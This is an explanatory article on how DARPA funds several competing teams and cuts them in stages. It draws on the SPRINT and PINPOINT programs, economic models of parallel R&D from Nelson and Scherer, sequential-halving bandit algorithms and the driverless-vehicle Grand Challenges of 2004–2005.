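# DARPA's multi-team programs and staged downselection

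## How DARPA funds several teams and drops some of them

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the part of the US Department of War that funds high-risk military research. The department was called the Department of Defense until 2025, and federal statutes still use that name. The government created DARPA after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, to prevent another such technical surprise.

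For many problems, DARPA funds several companies, universities or consortia at the same time to pursue the same goal, then stops funding some of them after a set period. This last step is called *downselection*. DARPA works this way because nobody knows at the outset which approach will succeed. The drawback is that it spends money on teams it later drops. South Korea and European institutions now run similar staged contests among developers of AI models.

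### Who runs a program

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Outside organizations, which the agency calls *performers*, do the research, while DARPA's staff choose the problems, pick the teams and judge the results. This requires few staff. An undated profile on HeroX, a prize competition website, lists about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, who oversee about 250 programs. DARPA reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026 and a request of $5.039 billion for 2027. These figures suggest two or three programs per manager and roughly $17 million a year per program, though the headcount may be several years old.

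A *program* is a research effort with one technical goal, a budget and an end date, and it usually lasts three to five years. The *program manager* who designs it is typically a scientist or engineer serving a term of four or five years, about as long as the program lasts. The manager defines the problem, writes the call for proposals, leads the selection of teams, monitors their work and recommends which should continue.

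The program manager reports to an *office director*, who heads one of six technical offices, recruits its program managers and oversees its mix of programs. The *agency director*, Stephen Winchell since May 2025, approves new programs, divides the budget among the offices and answers to the department and to Congress. The agency has no other layers of management. The Congressional Research Service report *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* describes a flat organization that gives its temporary managers autonomy and room to take risks.

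### From the call to the first contracts

One recent program, Speed and Runway Independent Technologies (SPRINT), went from an open call to a single builder between 2023 and 2025. DARPA runs it jointly with US Special Operations Command. According to DARPA's *SPRINT* page, the goal is an experimental aircraft that can cruise like a jet, at 400 to 450 knots (about 740 to 830 km/h), and hover like a helicopter over unprepared ground.

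DARPA usually invites possible bidders to a *proposers' day* before or soon after it publishes a call. The program manager explains what the agency wants, and companies look for partners. SPRINT's was held in Arlington, Virginia, on March 23, 2023. DARPA's meeting notice, *SPRINT Proposers Day* (2023), already set out every phase of the program and the design reviews that would close the early ones.

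DARPA most often issues the call as a *broad agency announcement*. It describes a capability that it lacks and leaves the means to the proposers, so several quite different approaches can enter the same program. In the call *SPeed and Runway INdependent Technologies (SPRINT)* (2023), DARPA asked each bidder to describe both a future operational aircraft and a smaller demonstrator that would prove the technology in flight.

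For smaller and faster projects, DARPA uses a *program announcement*, a standing document under which it releases individual topics as they come up. Under one such announcement, DARPA gives proposers at most 60 days to respond to a topic and aims to start work within 120 days of having the idea. The agency has also begun to use "innovative solutions openings". Under DARPA's *MXO Office-wide Innovative Solutions Opening* (2026), anyone may submit a short abstract over the course of a year, but only those the agency invites may submit a full proposal.

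DARPA's *Precision Inertial Navigation & Positioning On an Integrated Tesseract (PINPOINT)* (2026), a document from August, shows most clearly how proposers get from a call to a contract. PINPOINT is a program for very small motion sensors that would let missiles and drones navigate without GPS. Proposers had three weeks to submit an abstract and about four more to submit a full proposal. DARPA replies to each abstract, stating whether it is interested in the idea. The reply isn't binding, so a team can still submit a full proposal if DARPA discourages it, and encouragement doesn't guarantee an award.

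Reviewers then judge the full proposals on four criteria, in descending order of weight: scientific and technical merit, contribution to DARPA's mission, realism of cost and schedule, and the proposer's capabilities and experience. Federal rules for broad agency announcements do not require them to compare the proposals with one another, because the proposers are not all answering the same work statement. The highest-scoring proposals do not necessarily win. In a 2023 call for another program, DARPA added "program balance" to the grounds for awards, which presumably lets a manager pass over the second-best version of one idea for a different idea that scored slightly lower.

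SPRINT drew 13 bids, according to HigherGov's federal contract page *HR001124C0325*. In November 2023 DARPA chose four of the bidders, Defense Update reported: Aurora Flight Sciences (a subsidiary of Boeing), Bell Textron, Northrop Grumman and Piasecki Aircraft. So DARPA made its largest cut, from 13 bidders to four, on proposals alone, before it had paid anyone.

### Phases, options and the decision to continue

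A *phase* is a funded stretch of a program that ends in a test or review and a decision on which teams continue. An *interim test* is the measurement used to decide a cut. SPRINT has four phases, with a cut after each of the first two.

| Phase | Work | What closes it | Companies | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Concept, requirements | Conceptual design review | Aurora, Bell, Northrop Grumman, Piasecki | November 2023 |
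| 1B | Simulations, component tests, planning for construction and flight | Preliminary design review | Aurora, Bell | May 2024 |
| 2 | Detailed design, construction | Ground tests and certification | Bell | May or June 2025 |
| 3 | Flight tests | End of the flight program | Bell | Planned for early 2028 |

DARPA asked the SPRINT bidders for one proposal that covered Phase 1A as the *base* of the contract and Phase 1B as an *option*. An option is further work, on terms settled in advance, that the company commits to doing if the government wants it. *DARPA Contracting* (Nuckols 2025), a briefing from the agency's contracts office, says that the government usually exercises options unilaterally. DARPA can therefore drop a team easily, without terminating a contract or showing that anyone failed. If it does not exercise the option, the contract ends when the base work is complete.

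Northrop Grumman and Piasecki left this way. In May 2024 a DARPA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Aurora and Bell would go on to Phase 1B. DARPA had written in its call of maturing the "selected X-Plane design(s)", so it had not committed beforehand to keeping any particular number of teams. FlightGlobal called the two remaining approaches radically different. Aurora proposed a blended-wing-body aircraft with lifting fans inside it, and Bell proposed one whose rotors fold away for fast forward flight, so a flaw in one concept would probably not have made the other unworkable.

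A year later DARPA chose only Bell to finish the design, build the aircraft and fly it. The agency's program page lists the dates of both cuts and the teams DARPA kept, but doesn't include scores or reasons.

The sums in Aurora's contract help explain the timing. The contract had a face value of $4,193,311 just before Phase 1B. The Phase 1B order added $24,974,837, and the total had reached $33.3 million by the time the work ended in October 2025, according to HigherGov. A company in Phase 1B therefore cost DARPA six or seven times as much as a company in Phase 1A. Assuming Northrop Grumman and Piasecki had first-phase contracts of about Aurora's size, the two together cost about $8 million, a quarter of what the agency spent on Aurora. Most of the money that went to losing teams paid to keep a competitor to Bell during preliminary design. Construction costs even more, and keeping two companies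 in that phase would have meant paying for two aircraft. DefenseMirror reports a request of $55.2 million for SPRINT in fiscal 2026 alone, with one company left.

DARPA (2026) announced in March that Bell's aircraft, now the X-76, had passed its critical design review, the last check before construction, and that flight tests should begin in early 2028. The call set a goal of a first flight within 42 months of the contract award, or by May 2027, so the program is most of a year behind that goal. The flights will test whether Bell's concept works, but DARPA will not learn from them whether it picked the better design, because nobody is building Aurora's aircraft under the program.

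The interim tests in SPRINT were design reviews, in which officials examine drawings, analyses and the results of component trials. PINPOINT teams must deliver hardware. They have to give DARPA mathematical models by month 3, demonstrate every sensing component in a laboratory by month 12 and deliver three working prototypes by month 21, when an independent partner tests the devices at a government facility. A sensor for guided munitions must keep working after repeated shocks of 10,000 times the acceleration of gravity (10,000 g). One for drones must drift by less than a thousandth of a degree per hour while a test chamber simulates the temperatures of a day and a night. DARPA labels these figures illustrative, and elsewhere in the same call it suggests a shock requirement of only 1,000 g for the same phase.

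PINPOINT also omits the priced option. The call covers only the first of two 24-month phases, and DARPA asks only for a draft work plan and a rough cost for the second. Around month 20, it expects to invite every team to write a new proposal, and it will choose among them based on their results so far, the new proposals and the money available. Teams may merge or reorganize between phases. Compared with a priced option, this approach means a second round of paperwork for everyone and leaves the teams unsure of their future for longer, but DARPA does not have to set the terms for years three and four before seeing any sensors.

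### Contracts, other transactions and prizes

Aurora worked under a *procurement contract*, the ordinary way the government buys something for its own use. Such contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. DARPA normally reimburses the company's costs, and Aurora's contract added a fixed fee. A company on these terms should not lose money on the contracted work if DARPA drops it, but it needs an accounting system that satisfies government auditors, which many young firms lack.

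For those firms, DARPA can use an *other transaction* agreement, which is an agreement other than a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement. The acquisition regulation does not apply, and in the version for prototypes, the agency pays as the team reaches agreed milestones. Under PINPOINT's terms, those payments are fixed sums due only on successful completion, so a team that misses a milestone can go unpaid for it well before the phase ends. In a 2017 provision that accompanies the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* (2023), Congress told the Secretary of Defense to establish a preference for such agreements in research and prototyping, where circumstances suit. Nuckols notes that a separate version for research expects the performer to pay half the cost by default. Universities mostly receive grants or cooperative agreements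 instead.

Under *prize authority*, by contrast, payment comes after the achievement. Section 4025 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Prizes for Advanced Technology Achievements*, lets the Secretary of Defense, acting through certain senior officials, reward outstanding results in research and prototyping, provided that the department advertises the contest widely and picks the winners competitively. The reward may be cash or, since a 2021 amendment, a procurement contract. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering must now approve any prize worth more than $20 million and any competition that pays out more than $2 million in cash. Congress doubled both limits in December 2025. DARPA advertises prizes of up to $10 million, so its largest cash contests still need approval from outside the agency.

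### Three forms of competition, two rules for cutting

SPRINT is a *contracted downselection*. DARPA chooses a few teams based on their proposals, pays for their work from the first day, and later keeps some of them. The agency knows roughly what it will spend, and it can monitor each project because the contracts require the teams to report. However, it never sees the work of teams whose proposals were rejected.

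In a *prize challenge*, DARPA announces a task and a date and pays for results at the event. Teams that it does not fund can enter, as they did in its races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. The entrants bear most of the cost and risk, and a group with no track record can win with a working machine. Prize challenges suit tasks that teams can attempt with their own money and that judges can score in public, so they are poorly suited to developing a new military aircraft.

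DARPA can also evaluate each team against a standard without deciding in advance how many to keep. It does this in the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which examines companies' plans for useful quantum computers. A company stays in the program if it convinces the examiners, regardless of how the other companies do.

These forms use two rules for deciding which teams continue. Under a *threshold rule*, which DARPA's staff also call go/no-go, a team continues if it meets a fixed standard, however many others do. Under a *ranking rule*, a fixed number of top-ranked teams continue, however good or bad they are. Suppose six teams finish a phase and four meet the standard. A threshold rule keeps all four, while a ranking rule with two places drops two of them. If only one team meets the standard, the ranking rule still keeps two, and the agency pays for another phase of work that it has reason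 to think will fail.

The choice of rule affects the budget, since the agency knows beforehand how many teams it will fund only if it uses a ranking rule. It probably also affects how willing teams are to share what they learn. Companies that all expect to pass a threshold lose little by sharing, while those competing for a single place have a strong reason not to. In PINPOINT's first phase, DARPA requires all teams to sign an agreement to exchange data that the program generates, with protections for each firm's proprietary designs. It plans to relax this requirement in the second phase, when companies will be developing their own hardware and manufacturing methods.

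Few programs apply either rule alone. PINPOINT has pass/fail tests at the end of its first phase, but a team that passes must still win a place with a new proposal, and the number of places depends on the funds available. DARPA also reserves the right not to hold a second phase. In such a program, a team must meet the published standard to stay in, but meeting it may not be enough.

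## When extra teams are worth their cost

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, studied how many rival teams an agency should fund. Nelson (1959) built a mathematical model of this question in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. He favored running rival projects in the early, cheaper stages of development. He thought the case for doing so was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was quite unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes at little cost compared with the whole system.

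Richard Nelson published a fuller version in 1961, in which he warned against "damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". Scherer (2011) checked Nelson's argument in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found two gaps in it and added his own calculations.

### The chance that at least one team succeeds

Suppose that each team either solves the problem or fails, and that each has the same probability p of solving it. If the teams' fortunes are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

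1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.2, one team gives the agency a 20% chance of success. Two teams give 36%, three give 49%, five give 67% and ten give 89%. Five such teams are therefore more likely to produce a success than one team with a 50% chance. But each added team contributes less than the one before, because it matters only if all the others fail. The second team adds 16 percentage points, the fifth adds 8 and the tenth adds fewer than 3.

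The nth team raises the chance of success by p(1 − p)^(n−1), and it is worth funding if that increase, multiplied by the value of a solution, exceeds the team's cost. For a solution worth $100 million and teams that cost $10 million each, again with p = 0.2, the fourth team adds $10.2 million of expected value and the fifth adds $8.2 million, so the agency should fund four teams. If the solution is worth $200 million, the agency should fund seven.

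Nelson and Scherer both concluded that a more valuable result justifies more teams. Scherer adds that a lower chance of success per team does too, but this is true only up to a point. In the example with the $100 million solution, it is best to fund three teams if each has a 50% chance and four if each has a 20% chance. If each has a 5% chance, even one team is a bad investment, since it costs $10 million and adds $5 million of expected value. It is worth funding many very unlikely approaches only when each trial is very cheap or the payoff is very large. In one of Scherer's cases, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of leading to benefits of $25,000 a year for over two decades. If all the trials have to run at the same time, the best number is 108.

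### The expected best of several results

Most programs don't end in plain success or failure. One team's battery stores more energy than another's, and the agency wants the best one. Suppose the teams' results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a given mean and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely results scatter. The expected best of n independent results is then

mean + σ · e(n)

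where e(n) depends only on the number of teams. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates the expected distance between the highest and lowest of n results. Because the bell curve is symmetric, e(n) is half that distance: 0.56 for two teams, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

If battery teams reach 400 watt-hours per kilogram on average, with a standard deviation of 50, the agency can expect 428 from the better of two teams, 442 from the best of three, 458 from the best of five and 477 from the best of ten. The second team adds 28. Going from five teams to ten adds 19, or about 4 per team. A hundred teams would raise the expected best only to 525.

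The spread of results matters as much as the number of teams. If σ were 10 instead of 50, ten teams would improve on a single team by only 15 watt-hours per kilogram, and the agency would do better to give more money to one competent team. This arithmetic explains Nelson's condition that the buyer be unsure which design is best.

The value of each added team falls more slowly when a few results are worth far more than the rest. This pattern is common in innovation. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations brought in between 48% and 93% of total profits in the samples that he and others studied. If each approach has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 1, the second team raises the expected value of the best result by 8.9, and the tenth raises it by 3.8. If results instead followed a bell curve, the tenth team would add only about a tenth as much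 as the second.

Such lopsided payoffs also make it hard to learn from experience how many teams to fund. Scherer simulated them by throwing random darts at boards with 100 payoffs each, and repeated the experiment 40 times. At $8,000 a throw, 20 throws made an average profit of $80,650. Scherer remarks that the sets of 20 throws were lucky, and they must have been, because the average payoff on the boards was $7,032, less than the price of a throw. If 40 repetitions can mislead this badly, an agency can't tell from two or three programs whether it is funding the right number of teams.

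### Why five similar teams may be worth less than two different ones

Both formulas assume that the teams' results are independent. In practice, teams often use *correlated approaches*, which tend to fail together because they share an assumption, a component or a method.

A simple way to model this is to split each team's result into a part that all the teams share and a part of its own. The shared part might be how well a new material performs that every team relies on. Let ρ be the correlation between any two teams, which here equals the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. Funding more teams does nothing about the shared part, because it raises or lowers all the results together. The agency can only select among the teams' own parts, whose standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). The expected best becomes

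mean + σ · √(1 − ρ) · e(n)

Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, gave a general method for deriving the moments for equally correlated variables from those for independent ones. The table gives the gain over a single team, in units of σ.

| Teams | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
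| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |

Five teams with a correlation of 0.8 bring a gain of 0.52 and cost two and a half times as much as two independent teams, which bring a gain of 0.56. The two independent teams bring a larger gain whenever the correlation among the five exceeds about 0.76.

Shared assumptions similarly reduce the chance that at least one team succeeds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the principle behind all five designs is wrong, in which case every team fails. If the principle is right, each team independently has a 40% chance of success. Each team's overall chance is still 20%, as before, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds falls from 67% to 46%, and adding more teams can't raise it above 50%.

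It can therefore make sense to fund the weaker-looking of two proposals. Suppose an agency has chosen one team and is considering two candidates for a second. One is about as good as the first team and uses nearly the same method (ρ = 0.8). The other works independently, but reviewers expect a poorer result from it. If results follow a bell curve, the independent team adds more to the expected best result unless its own expected result is more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. This large margin supports DARPA's practice of listing "program balance" among its grounds for an award.

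Teams have good reasons to choose similar approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that many of the possible strategies for attacking a scientific problem are publicly known. Researchers who read the same papers will often consider the same strategy the most promising, so five companies that each choose sensibly may all bring the agency the same approach. A call for proposals that leaves the method open only permits variety, so the program manager has to select for it.

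### Why it pays to cut in stages

Nelson used a hypothetical fighter aircraft to show the value of being able to drop teams along the way. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and shows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 0.4 probability of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at the same time, then develops a single design, choosing a good one if there is one.

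Scherer reports Nelson's results for one and two prototypes. The other parallel rows in the table follow from the same assumptions, and Scherer added the last row. In the final column, each month costs $1 million, as in Nelson's analysis.

| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 in parallel | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
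| 3 in parallel | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 in parallel | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to 3, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one. There is a 24% chance that the first design is poor and the second good, and in that case the second prototype saves $50 million of development. Its average saving is therefore $12 million, and it costs $10 million. A third prototype saves an average of only $7.2 million in development, which is less than it costs, so it is worth building only if time is valuable. If each month is worth $1 million, three prototypes are best.

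The savings depend on the right to stop funding a team after an early phase. If the Air Force had to carry both designs through full development, it would spend $180 million on average instead of $88 million. It would get the same aircraft on the same date, because the prototypes had already shown which design to prefer. An early phase is in effect an *option* in both the financial and contractual senses, because the agency pays a small sum for the right to fund a team's next phase. The option is worth most when the early phase is cheap, its results are informative and the next phase is expensive. SPRINT had the right cost structure for this because its first phase was cheap.

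Industrial laboratories have long pursued several options at once and then narrowed them. Scherer recalls that in 1934, during the search that led to nylon, DuPont synthesized 81 compounds and took five into further experiments. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, describe pursuing several approaches until a clear choice is possible, which gives a manager better information as well as a hedge against failure.

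Scherer's main objection was that Nelson had compared parallel prototypes only with a single one. The Air Force could also build one prototype, test it, and start on another design only if the first proved poor, as in the last row of the table. With up to three tries, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any parallel strategy, but takes 65.7 months. The case for parallel teams therefore depends on the value of time. With Nelson's figures, two parallel prototypes are better than up to three successive ones once a month's delay costs more than about $510,000. Delay may well cost more than that for a military agency that fears a technical surprise, but a university laboratory with no deadline is often better off trying ideas one at a time, especially if it can learn from each failure what to try next.

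A funder can also start with a few teams and add more if they all fail. Scherer calculated the most profitable schedules for trials that each had a 1% chance of success. Spreading the trials over two periods instead of one raised profits substantially, because an early success made the later trials unnecessary. Adding a third and fourth period raised profits little further. The average time to finish grew from 1 year with one period to 1.42 years with two and 1.92 years with four.

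The atomic bomb program of the Second World War is the extreme case in which saving time was worth almost any price. In May 1942 the US government was supporting five ways of producing the explosive material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and it took four of them as far as production. According to Scherer, officials' ranking of the methods' prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favorites in December 1941, but the government canceled the plant within a year because the technology proved intractable. Poorer countries later came to prefer that method. If officials had bet on a single approach at the end of 1941, they might easily have picked one that could not produce the material in time.

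### Sequential halving

Nelson's aircraft program has only one cut. Computer scientists have studied how to spread a fixed budget over several cuts as part of the *multi-armed bandit* problem, which is named after slot machines. A player has a limited number of pulls to find the best of several machines whose average payouts are unknown. Each pull gives only a noisy estimate of that machine's average.

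Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) proposed a simple method called *sequential halving* in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. It divides the budget equally among the rounds and each round's share equally among the surviving contenders, then drops the worse half after each round until one remains. According to *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii, 2024), programmers now use it to tune machine learning systems and in game-playing programs descended from AlphaZero.

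A program with eight teams and 120 units of money needs three rounds of halving to get down to one team. Splitting the money equally gives each round 40 units.

| Round | Teams | Units per team | Total so far for each team in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 35 |

Under equal funding, each of the eight teams would get 15 units, and the agency would choose among them at the end. Halving spends the same total but gives the eventual winner 35 units. The agency also learns the most about the two finalists, which are the hardest teams to choose between. If random error shrinks with the square root of the money spent, as it does for repeated measurements, the final comparison has about a third less error than under equal funding. However, the first cut has 1.7 times as much error as the equal-funding comparison, because each team has received only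 5 units by then instead of 15.

The *share spent on dropped teams*, the fraction of a program's total spending that went to teams later cut, is a simple measure of what redundancy cost. Under halving, the four teams cut after the first round receive 20 units in total, the two cut after the second receive 30, and the runner-up receives 35. Together they receive 85 of the 120 units, or 71%. Under equal funding, the seven losing teams out of eight receive 105 of the 120 units, or 88%.

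The 71% share covers only the contest. If the agency then spends another 400 units to develop the winner, the share for the whole program falls to 16%. In Nelson's example with two prototypes, the share is about 11% of the expected cost. In SPRINT, the three companies that DARPA dropped received a total of a little over $40 million. If Bell's early contracts were about as large as Aurora's, and DARPA spent all of the $55 million requested for fiscal 2026, roughly a third of the money up to that point went to dropped teams. That share will fall as Bell builds and flies its aircraft. A low share doesn't prove that an agency spent well, because a program that funds only one team has a share of zero even if that team fails.

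Karnin and colleagues proved that halving comes close to the best that any method can do with a fixed budget. The difficulty of choosing depends mostly on how close the contenders are. Judges need about four times as much evidence to separate two contenders that are half as far apart, but picking the wrong one of two close contenders does little harm. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) gives a worst-case bound on how far the chosen contender is expected to fall short of the best one. The bound is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of contenders to budget, so quadrupling the budget halves it.

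These results assume that the evidence about each contender is equally noisy. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) extends halving to contenders with different noise levels by changing how each round divides its measurements among them. Engineers can usually predict the performance of a familiar design better than that of a radical one, so giving both the same test budget may leave the agency knowing much less about the radical design.

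A research team also differs from a slot machine in that it improves as it spends. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied a problem closer to funding research teams, in which each contender's performance approaches a final level at an unknown speed. They tested halving on choosing settings for machine learning programs, which improve step by step during training. Halving typically reached about the same accuracy as the standard methods in a tenth of the time.

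In the eight-team example, suppose the two best teams need 35 units each before anyone can see which is better. Halving gives them that much for 120 units in total, while funding all eight teams equally would take 280. Halving works only if the weaker teams are visibly behind when they are cut, and four are cut after 5 units each. Jamieson and Talwalkar could not guarantee this in general, because when nobody knows how fast a contender will improve, no record of slow progress can rule out that it would have finished first.

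The worst-case guarantees are also less favorable to halving when there are few contenders. If two contenders are close and the others are far behind, the budget that guarantees the right choice is larger for halving than for equal funding with eight contenders, about the same with 16, and clearly smaller with 32. DARPA rarely funds more than a handful of teams in one program, so the bandit theorems offer only modest support for staging. Nelson's argument that early phases cost much less than later ones is stronger.

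### Objections to funding several teams

Critics of parallel funding complain first of duplicated effort. Eight teams may each write the same simulation software or repeat the same failed experiment. A higher chance of success justifies some of this duplication, but not all of it. Tandon's *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to show that competing firms may together do too much research, partly because too many of them enter the race. A single funder is better able to avoid this because it decides how many teams to pay and can stop when the next one adds less than it costs. It can also make teams share basic data, as DARPA does in the first phase of PINPOINT. Scherer finds that learning between simultaneous projects strengthens the case for running them in parallel. This leaves out the risk that teams that see each other's results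 early may converge on the same approach, which makes them more likely to succeed or fail together. It is safer to share measurements and test methods early and keep the designs separate.

Thin funding is a more serious problem, because budgets are limited and many projects have a minimum useful size. If a team needs 10 units to build anything that judges can test, a first round of 5 units per team is wasted. The remedy is to start with fewer teams. With four teams and two rounds, the same 120 units give each team 15 units in the first round and each of the two finalists 30 more in the second. The winner receives 45 units, and the share spent on dropped teams falls from 71% to 63%. Even this doesn't help in some fields, because the decisive experiment is a single very large expense, such as training a large AI model.

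Parallel funding may also split scarce talent. If only a few dozen people in the world understand a problem, five teams will each have a fraction of them. Suppose a single team with all the best people would have a 50% chance of success. Five independent teams would together match that if each had about a 13% chance. So the split does no harm as long as each team keeps at least a quarter of the single team's chance. That seems plausible if the problem needs one good idea, but not if it needs a large, experienced organization. If the teams' approaches are correlated, each team would need a higher chance to match the single team. The agency often can't choose the single team anyway, since the experts work for rival companies and universities and would not all move.

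### Assumptions that fail in practice

Nobody knows p, σ or ρ when a program starts. Program managers can estimate costs from proposals, but they have little basis for saying whether a new kind of sensor has a 10% or a 30% chance of working, and that difference can change the best number of teams. The formulas are therefore more useful for comparisons than for exact answers. A manager who can't estimate the correlation can still ask what single discovery would make two proposals both fail, and choose a pair with no obvious shared risk of this kind.

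The models also assume that the interim test is more reliable than it is. In Nelson's model, a prototype reveals a design's quality perfectly, and the best-of-n formula assumes that the agency can recognize the best result. Errors in the test reduce the value of every added team and affect how many teams an agency should keep at each cut.

Another assumption is that one solution is enough. Scherer points out that a second success has its own value when successful results differ in useful ways, which strengthens the case for parallel work. In PINPOINT, for example, missile and drone sensors have to meet different demands, so the program could reasonably end with two winners. It would then be a mistake to count the money spent on the second-best team as the cost of redundancy.

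Finally, the formulas treat each team's chance of success as the same however many rivals it has, but real companies react to the odds. A company that sees seven competitors for a single place may work harder, or it may keep its best engineers on other business and treat the contract as paid study. Teams also break up after a cut, as people take other jobs and companies reassign laboratories. The cheap strategy of trying one design after another works only if the next team is still there when its turn comes, and after two or three years without funding it may not be.

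## Open entry in the Grand Challenges of 2004 to 2007

To join SPRINT or PINPOINT, a team has to persuade DARPA's reviewers with a written proposal. For the Grand Challenges, three races for driverless vehicles held between 2004 and 2007, a team instead qualified by showing DARPA a working vehicle. The races were open to teams that DARPA had never funded or heard of.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. In its report to Congress on the 2005 race, DARPA (2006) said that one of its aims was to attract people who had never worked on a defense program.

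| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that applied | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Teams DARPA visited | – | 118 | 53 |
| Teams at the qualifying event | 21 | 43 | 35 |
| Teams chosen for the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Vehicles that finished | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets with traffic |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Prizes awarded | None | $2 million | $3.5 million |

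### The first race, 2004

DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross the Mojave Desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, within the time limit. Only seven of the 21 vehicles in the qualifying round completed the short obstacle course at California Speedway, but the judges also passed eight that came close. Two teams withdrew just before the start on March 13, 2004, so 13 vehicles attempted the race, according to Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge*. DARPA counts all 15 in its own accounts.

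Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team had prepared most thoroughly. DARPA handed out the route about three hours before the start, and 14 of the team's members went over it meter by meter against satellite images and terrain models. Their driverless Humvee, Sandstorm, covered about 7.3 miles, farther than any other vehicle. Then its left wheels climbed a gravel bank on a mountain bend, and it stuck there with its wheels spinning. (DARPA's publications give anything from 7 to 7.5 miles for this run.)

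A buggy built by engineers from Elbit, an Israeli defense contractor, got stuck at almost the same time. When the two teams compared notes, they suspected that both vehicles had failed because of how they relied on satellite positioning. If so, this was a small case of correlated approaches.

Nobody won the money. At the finish-line reception Tony Tether, DARPA's director, announced another race with a prize of $2 million.

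### How DARPA cut 195 teams to 23 in 2005

Thirty-five teams, about a third of the 2004 applicants, returned, and 160 new teams joined them. The permit for the desert route allowed at most 25 vehicles, so DARPA set up three rounds of selection.

Each team first had to send a five-minute video of its vehicle in operation. At least two technical staff members judged each video on whether the vehicle complied with the rules and suited the desert, how capable its sensors and navigation equipment were, how well the team demonstrated them, and whether the vehicle might complete the route. Senior managers then reviewed the results. Of the 195 applicants, 59 never sent a video, and DARPA rejected only 18 of the 136 that did.

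In May 2005, pairs of officials spent two and a half hours with each of the remaining 118 teams. Every vehicle made three runs over a standard course of about 200 meters, with turns and obstacles. The officials assessed whether it stayed within the boundaries, avoided the obstacles and kept a reasonable speed, as well as the team's plans for staff, resources and testing. DARPA invited 40 teams to the next round and kept nine more as alternates, so this short drive eliminated more teams than any other test in the contest.

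The semifinal, which DARPA called the National Qualification Event, lasted eight days. Vehicles drove a 2.5-mile route with a narrow gate, a steep hill, a parked vehicle to pass and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked satellite signals. Each team could make at least three runs. DARPA judged them on staying within the course, avoiding obstacles and finishing quickly, and chose 23 finalists. In June, it had planned to choose 20, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA picks 40 semi-finalists for robot race* (2005).

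DARPA published the criteria for each cut but not their weights, so a team couldn't tell whether a slow, clean run would beat a fast one that clipped an obstacle. The published run results suggest that the judges gave more weight to a team's best or latest run than to its total. Gray Team, made up of employees of a Louisiana insurance company and students from Tulane University, completed only one run. It ranked 23rd in total gates passed, behind two teams that DARPA left out, but finished fourth in the desert. If DARPA had ranked the teams by total gates and kept to its planned 20 places, it would have cut one of the five vehicles that could drive the whole course.

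DARPA told Congress that scores at each of the three rounds correlated with performance in the race, and that this validated the method. The claim is plausible, but the agency gave no figures. More importantly, it could check the correlations only among teams it had kept. The 75 teams it visited and did not advance never drove in the desert, so nobody knows how many would have beaten a finalist.

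### Princeton's second site visit

Princeton University's team comes closest to filling that gap, because DARPA first passed it over and then changed its mind. According to *2005 Grand Challenge*, by the team's own organization, Princeton Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (PAVE), the vehicle followed its satellite route well at the May site visit but failed to avoid several trash cans. DARPA did not select the team as a semifinalist, but named it an alternate and scheduled another visit for the end of August.

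The students spent the three months between the visits developing and testing the vehicle, and it drove flawlessly at the second visit. DARPA admitted Princeton and two other alternates to the semifinal. Princeton's vehicle had two poor runs there, but its last was nearly perfect, and DARPA gave it the tenth starting place in the final.

Princeton's vehicle dropped out after 9.6 miles. Its software did not delete obstacles the vehicle had already passed, and thousands accumulated until the computers could no longer keep up. The team fixed the fault by changing one line of code in three places. They later took the vehicle back to the desert, where it drove most of the course by itself, although people had to steer it around mud and ruts.

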